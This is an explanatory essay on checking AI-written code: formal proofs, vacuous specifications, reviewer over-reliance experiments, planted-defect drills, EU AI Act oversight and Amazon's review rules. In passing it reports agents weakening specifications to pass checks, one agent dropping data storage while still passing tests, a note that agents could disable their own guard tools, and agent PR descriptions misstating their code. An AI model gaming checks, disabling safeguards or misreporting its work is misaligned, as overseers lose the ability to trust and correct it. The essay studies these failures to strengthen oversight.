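One of their examples of a behavioral rule is idempotence, which means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. For the payments company, the rule would be that repeating a payment request never charges the customer again. A program could simulate thousands of payments with late, missing and repeated replies from the bank, and look for any customer who was charged twice. This would expose the double charge, provided the simulated bank can reply late.

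Even thousands of simulations cover only some possible cases. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

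The project started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications (precise statements of what the software must do), and Claude then proved that the programs met them. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (an error that writes data outside its assigned memory) in the widely used library libexpat.

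The proofs cover only 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of Linux running on RISC-V chips, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most company computers use other chips, but a week later Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on the much more common x86 design. A more important limit for the payments company is that a program proven not to crash could still charge a customer twice.

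People can accept these proofs without trusting Claude, because a separate program checks them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an especially good job for language models. If the model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, extends this idea to solvers, which are programs that search for a way to satisfy a list of conditions. A security analyst might use one to ask whether any sequence of steps lets an attacker into a system. If the solver finds one, the analyst can try it. If the answer is that none exists, there is nothing to inspect, so Philipp requires the solver to supply a certificate. Here is a version of his small example, with two switches, *x* and *y*, and four conditions:

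1. *x* is on or *y* is on.
2. *x* is on or *y* is off.
3. *x* is off or *y* is on.
4. *x* is off or *y* is off.

The certificate for "no solution" has two steps. The first uses conditions 1 and 2 to show that *x* must be on, since if *x* were off, *y* would have to be both on and off. The second combines that result with conditions 3 and 4 to show that no setting works, since with *x* on, *y* would again have to be both on and off. Finding such an argument can take a huge search, but the certificate lists which conditions to combine, so the checker doesn't need to search and can be simple enough for someone to prove it correct.

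In Philipp's system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, including the checkers, and people review only the specifications. The agents might try to cheat, for example by weakening a specification until it is trivial to meet, so the system blocks the agents that write the code from editing the specifications. A separate agent also reruns every check from a clean start, following Philipp's rule that "Evidence produced by an agent about its own work does not count."

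The system certified all 3,726 solver answers from verifying 20 software packages. Philipp also found errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers, which supports his decision not to trust them by default. When he planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the rules around them failed in six places. He then fixed those failures.

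### Whether the specification is right

If someone specifies the payment-confirmation rule as "more than $100" instead of "$100 or more", the assistant's faulty function from the earlier example will satisfy the specification, and the proof will be valid. Philipp acknowledges that his own system has this problem, because protecting a specification from changes also preserves its mistakes.

A specification may also require almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, using an earlier team's method. Dafny programmers use an "ensures" clause to state what must be true of a function's result. On a standard set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. However, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no ensures clause, so the verifier had checked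 things like whether the program would finish, but not whether its answers were right.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had an ensures clause that referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting 99.1% as the share of "verified" programs, though they note that a clause without such a reference can still be meaningful. They don't blame the model or the earlier team, because the examples in the prompt had no ensures clauses.

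They also tested their own system, which always ties the proof to a specification. On two sets of Rust programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though some failures may have other causes, such as faulty tests. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any result that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7 still passes verification.

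People can catch this by testing the specification on answers they already know to be right or wrong. A good specification for the largest number would accept 7 and reject 0. For the confirmation rule, someone would try a payment of exactly $100. This takes much less effort than reading the whole program, but it works only if someone thinks to test the right case.

People often leave requirements unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the result still passed every test. Wayne (2026), who teaches a formal language for designing software, explains in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that you need to define a property before you can verify it.

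Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the work moves to writing specifications. Their company sells formal verification, so it has an interest in the subject, but their point fits the results above. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft researchers built around this shift. A team agrees on what the software should do before an agent writes it, and a proof then replaces line-by-line review. Tests cover the parts that can't be proved. A diagram in the paper shows people spending more time on planning and much less on review, but the paper notes that these times are illustrative, not measured.

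### Cost and delay

Checking every artifact on its own evidence costs more than accepting whatever approved tools produce, but it can cost less than having a person review everything. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 100 of which touch sensitive code. Having a person review every change at $15 each costs $15,000. Running automated checks on every change at 50 cents each, then spending $60 per sensitive change on independent testing and careful review, costs $6,500.

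The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly. If 2% of the 900 changes that the company treats as routine are sensitive, 18 sensitive changes get no human review. The company could look for such mistakes by having someone read a random 5% of the routine changes, which would cost another $675.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If a change has to pass five checks, and each wrongly blocks 3% of good changes independently of the others, about 14% of good changes will be blocked (1 − 0.97⁵). Rose and colleagues likewise expect a new access system to turn away some legitimate requests until administrators have tuned it. Without that tuning, developers will press for exemptions, and the company may end up trusting approved accounts again.

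Automated checks can run in parallel, so the wait is usually for the slowest one or for a person. Strong checks may also speed up some work. Lorica gives the example of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing data always returns the original. If an agent rewrites the program for speed and the proof still holds, nobody has to reread the code to confirm that property.

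### Reports and advice

Much of what AI tools produce cannot be tested automatically. No program can prove that a market forecast is sound or that a legal strategy is wise, so a company that insisted on proof would have to stop using AI for such work.

Most reports contain parts that a program or an assistant can check. A search of a legal database would have shown that at least two cases cited in the *Lacey v. State Farm* brief didn't exist, and comparing the quotations with the sources would have exposed the invented ones. A lawyer would still have had to judge whether the real cases supported the argument. Similarly, software can recalculate the totals in a financial report, while an accountant decides whether the assumptions make sense.

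Philipp has a useful practice for the rest. Each product of his system comes with a trust manifest, a list of everything the checks didn't establish and the user still has to take on trust. A consultant's report could include one too, recording that someone had looked up every source and recalculated every figure, that a named partner had read the recommendations, and that nobody had tested the sales forecast. The client would then know which parts deserve a closer look, which they couldn't learn from the words "produced with an approved tool".

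### Trust in the checker

A company that admits code based on evidence has to trust whatever produces that evidence. Rose and colleagues raise this concern about access, since anyone who can change the rules for granting it can let in almost anything. They want administrators to log and audit every such change. At the payments company, an edit to the merge rules would deserve at least as much scrutiny as an edit to the login code.

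Kleppmann argues that it is very hard to get a false proof past the checker, because the checker is a small program that has itself been verified. This is a good reason to trust the checker, but it doesn't cover the software around it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes testing a verified compression program and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software on which programs in the Lean language run. Philipp's own list of what remains trusted includes compilers, the programs that read input files, and people's review of the specifications. The tools that protect the specifications also run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

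Still, the company is better off relying on a checker than on the tool's approval. The checker stays the same from one change to the next, so the company can test it thoroughly with planted errors. It also examines the specific property that matters, such as whether a retry can charge a customer twice. Unlike the security office's approval, it therefore meets Jøsang's condition that every link in a chain of trust concern the same purpose.

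The word "verified" can still mislead people, as "approved" does. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but says people mean many different things by "formally verified", and hearing the phrase doesn't give him much confidence in a system. A reviewer who sees it on the payment code might assume the amounts are right when the proof shows only that the code doesn't crash. Stating the exact property next to the result would help, as long as the reviewer reads it. But an engineer who signs off 20 specifications a day, nearly all of them fine, has as much reason to stop reading closely as the colleague who reviewed the forty lines.

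## What makes human reviewers check more

An engineer who signs off 20 specifications a day works from what her tools display, so changing what they display can change how closely she checks.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people verify an AI's answers. The AI filled in a table of facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The 162 participants, recruited online, marked each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong by asking the AI for plausible mistakes, which they then edited to match the style of the correct answers.

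A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the rest saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
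| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (approximate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the first two if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People who read explanations trusted the AI more and decided faster. They were also worse at detecting wrong answers, by 1.18 standard deviations compared with the full article and 1.78 compared with passages, which are very large gaps for an experiment of this kind.

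The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance (p = .08), because people with explanations rarely rejected a right answer, which made up for the errors they missed. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for those with the full article. An organization that measured only overall accuracy would choose the explanations, even though people who used them missed 60% of the errors, which might be acceptable for a table about grouse but not for payments.

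Irons and colleagues distinguish tools that gather information from tools that recommend a decision. Someone who reads three passages still has to compare them with the answer, while an explanation already includes that comparison. People shown passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because the passages didn't contain enough to confirm them. For answers that summarized several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, though its lead over passages could be due to chance.

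The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from explanations. The researchers instructed the language model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would "check the answer". (For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why they were wrong.) Participants with explanations also couldn't open the article, whereas a code reviewer always has the code. And the participants were members of the public with little at stake in a 17-minute task.

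### What an assistant should report about its work

The description of a pull request is also an explanation, and when an assistant writes it, the reviewer is reading the assistant's case for its own change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined 23,247 changes by five coding agents and found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 1.7% of them. Most often, the description claimed something the code didn't do. Projects still accepted 28.3% of the mismatched changes, compared with 80.0% of the others. The rate may have been lower because reviewers noticed the mismatches or because the changes were bad in other ways.

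A description can also be accurate and leave out what matters. "Retries payment requests that time out, with two passing tests" is a true description of the code that charges customers twice. A more useful one would be:

> Both tests pass, and both simulate a bank that never answers. I didn't test a bank that takes the money and answers late, and I assumed that the bank ignores repeated requests.

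The colleague now knows what to ask and can look up the assumption in the bank's documentation. The results with passages suggest that the assistant should link to the relevant page instead of arguing that the assumption is safe. It should also link its claim that the tests passed to the test system's own record, because an assistant can be wrong about what it ran.

None of this evidence shows that such a statement would raise a reviewer's detection rate. An assistant that missed the late reply couldn't list it as untested, and a reviewer might assume the list was complete. The list also has to be short, because nobody would read through the thousands of things a coding assistant could truthfully say it hadn't tested.

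### Warnings and known weaknesses

Blanchard and colleagues found in their review that a general notice about AI mistakes has weak and mixed effects. One likely reason is that the notice, like an approval, is the same for every output. It costs almost nothing, which may be why so many organizations rely on it.

Information about a particular piece of work seems to affect reviewers more than the general notice does. The students in Tang and colleagues' study checked code more in some ways when they knew a model had written it. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI's first-person expressions of doubt lowered people's trust and made their answers more accurate. But if an assistant expressed doubt about everything it wrote, its doubts would be no more informative than the general notice.

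Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested the effect of telling people why a specific piece of advice might be wrong. One group answered 30 science questions, and a group of doctors diagnosed 30 written patient cases. For each problem, participants gave their own answer, saw advice from a simulated AI, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right between 64% and 71% of the time, depending on the version.

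Some participants saw one or two reasons for doubt alongside the AI's advice, but only when they had just rated their trust at 9 or 10. In those cases, the reasons reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing the reasons every time helped less, and in one of the three settings, people with high trust did worse than with no reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading the reasons closely when they see them every time.

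It is hard to tell when someone trusts the AI too much. The participants reported their trust after every problem, which reviewers at work would soon find annoying. The researchers also tried to infer trust from people's behavior, but the estimates weren't good enough. A company could instead have an AI raise objections only after a reviewer had approved, say, 20 changes in a row without a comment. The researchers didn't test this rule, and 20 quick approvals might be correct.

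A description of where a tool tends to fail avoids this problem because it depends on the task, not the reviewer's state of mind. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of cases. Across three tasks with 225 participants, these descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and encouraging them to follow it where it did well.

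At the payments company, the description might be "this assistant's changes to payment code have needed a fix 15% of the time, and its other changes less than 1%". A reviewer who knows this can spend his time on the payment changes, where he is most likely to find errors. But someone has to collect those figures, and they may be wrong as soon as the vendor replaces the model. If the description is wrong about where the assistant is weak, reviewers will spend less time on the changes that contain the errors.

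### Deciding before seeing the advice

Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's. A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion.

The best-known test, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), tried three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. One had people make their own decision before seeing the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and the third showed the answer only on request. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. Because the main result combines the three designs, it is only partial evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance.

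Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't eliminate over-reliance. Everyone in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments answered first, but doctors who had initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis still switched to it 26% of the time at high trust and 8% at lower trust. Doctors with low trust had the opposite problem, rejecting 68% of the correct AI diagnoses they had initially disagreed with. In the science task, a compulsory ten-second pause after the advice appeared reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. Such a pause is a minor delay for an occasional decision, but reviewers would resent it on every change.

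Questions asked after the AI has done its work may be less effective. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people evaluate AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were. Some then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and some did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

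People asked the assumptions question over-relied less than those asked the what-if question, but neither group differed reliably from the control group, which was asked no question. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no question (an odds ratio of 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, but their results don't show that it works better than asking nothing. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so asking reviewers which prompt they like is a poor way to choose one.

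This experiment doesn't test deciding first, because everyone had already read the draft and formed an opinion of it. In code review, deciding first would mean reading the task and listing what could go wrong before opening the code. For the payment retry, the colleague might spend a couple of minutes writing "no reply, late reply, two replies", then look for each case in the forty lines. He should also make his list before reading an AI's review, since the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study mostly commented where the AI already had. The method works poorly for someone who doesn't know the system well enough to predict its problems.

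### Answering for the result

People also check more when they expect to explain their decisions. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students work with an automated aid on a simulated flight task. Students made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability apparently gave them a reason to verify the aid's output. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most interventions because the study measured errors directly, but students in a laboratory have much less to do than a reviewer with a deadline.

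What reviewers are held accountable for can affect how carefully they check. A developer whose manager counts merged changes has a reason to approve quickly, and the company that He and colleagues studied had set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes. To make the colleague accountable for accuracy, the payments company could trace the double charge back to his review and ask him to explain what he had checked. Feeling responsible may not be enough, since the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot also said they felt responsible.

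Reviewers may become defensive if the company blames them for every defect they miss but never for a delay. They then have a reason to block good changes and demand evidence they don't need. They may also hide their mistakes. It would be fairer to judge them on whether they did the agreed checks than on whether a defect got through, because even careful reviewers miss some defects.

### Planting errors on purpose

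An organization can plant defects and count how many its reviewers miss, which it can't do with real defects, at least until customers complain.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with AI output. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes an AI system's advice worse by editing it or by instructing the model to make a mistake. A user who spots and rejects the mistake passes. The researchers compare the drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send their own staff.

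To run a drill, the payments company would first choose a mistake that is serious but not obvious, such as removing the code that recognizes a repeated request. It would then decide how to prevent harm, for example by having the merge system block the change even if the reviewer approves it. After the drill, it would confirm that the bad code was gone and tell the reviewer what had happened. Hunter and colleagues recommend a simple warning for people who miss a mistake, then training if they keep missing them. If many people fail, the company should consider changing the process.

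Hunter and colleagues also describe how drills can go wrong. Employees may become anxious about being tricked or start rejecting good advice. Some may avoid the drills by switching to AI tools that the company doesn't monitor, which would defeat the purpose of approving tools. In a hospital, a drill might coincide with an emergency. Where an error could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

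Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills but report no trial showing that the drills make people more careful. Their test also doesn't fully measure over-reliance as they define it, which is following AI advice on a problem one would have solved better alone. A reviewer who misses a bug planted in AI-written code might have missed it in a colleague's code too. To find out, the company would have to plant similar bugs in code that reviewers believe a person wrote.

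Airport security has used planted threats for many years. While a screener examines real luggage, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a bag. The software tells the screener that it was a test if they flag the image, and reports the miss if they don't. This method, called threat image projection, lets supervisors measure each screener's detection rate and gives screeners practice at spotting threats they would otherwise rarely see.

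Experiments published in 2007 give good reason to expect the practice to help. Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterward, when they got no feedback. Most of the other remedies they tried failed. Code reviewers might benefit in the same way, although their task is less visual.

#### Calculating a detection rate

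Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted defects. His estimated detection rate is 60%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from about 39% to 78%.

The uncertainty grows when the company uses this rate to estimate how many real defects escaped. If the reviewer found 30 real defects in the same period, a rate of 60% implies that 50 reached him and he missed 20. At 78%, he missed about eight, and at 39%, he missed about 47.

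To narrow the interval to roughly ten points either way, the company would need about 92 planted defects per reviewer, which would take almost two years at one a week. Combining the reviewers' results is more practical. If ten reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted defects, the interval for the team is about 53% to 67%, or somewhat wider if some reviewers are much better than others.

A team could also plant defects to find out whether approving a tool changes how well people check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, it would need about 170 planted defects before the approval and 170 after. That is feasible for a large company but not for a small one.

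#### How planted defects differ from real ones

Planted defects are often easier to find than real ones. People tend to plant a bug by changing a correct line, such as replacing "less than" with "more than", and the result may look odd next to the surrounding code. Many real defects are cases the code doesn't handle, like the late reply from the bank, so there is no odd line to notice.

Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of obvious defects and 25% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted defects are obvious, he will catch 81% of them. If 80% of the real defects that reach him are subtle, because the developer and the tests have removed the others, he will catch only 39% of those. A company that judged its review by the planted defects would think the catch rate was about twice what it is.

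Planting defects also makes them more common. If 1% of changes contain a real defect and the company adds a planted one to another 4%, reviewers encounter defects five times as often. That may make them more alert, which is good for safety, but then the measured rate won't apply once planting stops. People who know a drill is under way may also read more carefully than usual.

The best defects to plant are probably ones that escaped in the past, since they are known to be able to get past a reviewer. A few months after fixing the double charge, the payments company could put the same mistake into a different change and see whether anyone finds it. However, escaped defects overrepresent what reviewers find hardest, so the detection rate would underestimate how often reviewers catch defects in general.

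### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some rules try to make checking compulsory. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output, and override or stop them.

The article also requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Because the requirement is about awareness and sets no minimum detection rate, a provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual. The evidence on general warnings gives little reason to expect that awareness alone will make people check more.

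Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate checks should reduce the risk that one person simply follows the other.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to systems embedded in products from August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new schedule covers the part of the Act that includes Article 14.

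The article will probably matter more to recruiters like those in Dell'Acqua's study than to the payments company. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, but an assistant that writes code for retrying payments probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site suffered several outages, including a six-hour one in which customers couldn't check out. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, planned new safeguards on engineers' use of AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

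In a public statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the outages it had reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

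Internal documents suggest that managers were more worried than the statement implies. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Financial Times also reported that a document for the outage meeting had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The sign-off rule remains disputed, while the plan for more friction comes from documents that CNBC reported.

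The reported rule would have had drawbacks, whether or not Amazon adopted it. If ten junior engineers each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 25 hours of senior engineers' time each week. Some seniors would probably approve changes without reading them, as reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied seem to have done with much of their extra work. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes also gives junior engineers a reason not to mention that they used AI.

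A rule about AI-assisted changes might not have prevented the one outage that Amazon linked to an AI tool, either. The engineer acted on bad advice, and the rule would have helped only if someone had counted that action as an AI-assisted change. More friction for changes to critical systems would have applied however the engineer got the idea.

Amazon has confirmed a rule of that kind at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. It introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use, after a separate incident there in December 2025 that it attributed to misconfigured access controls. The company said such incidents can happen with any developer tool, with or without AI. Because the requirement depends on what someone wants to access, engineers can't avoid it by not mentioning that they used an AI tool.
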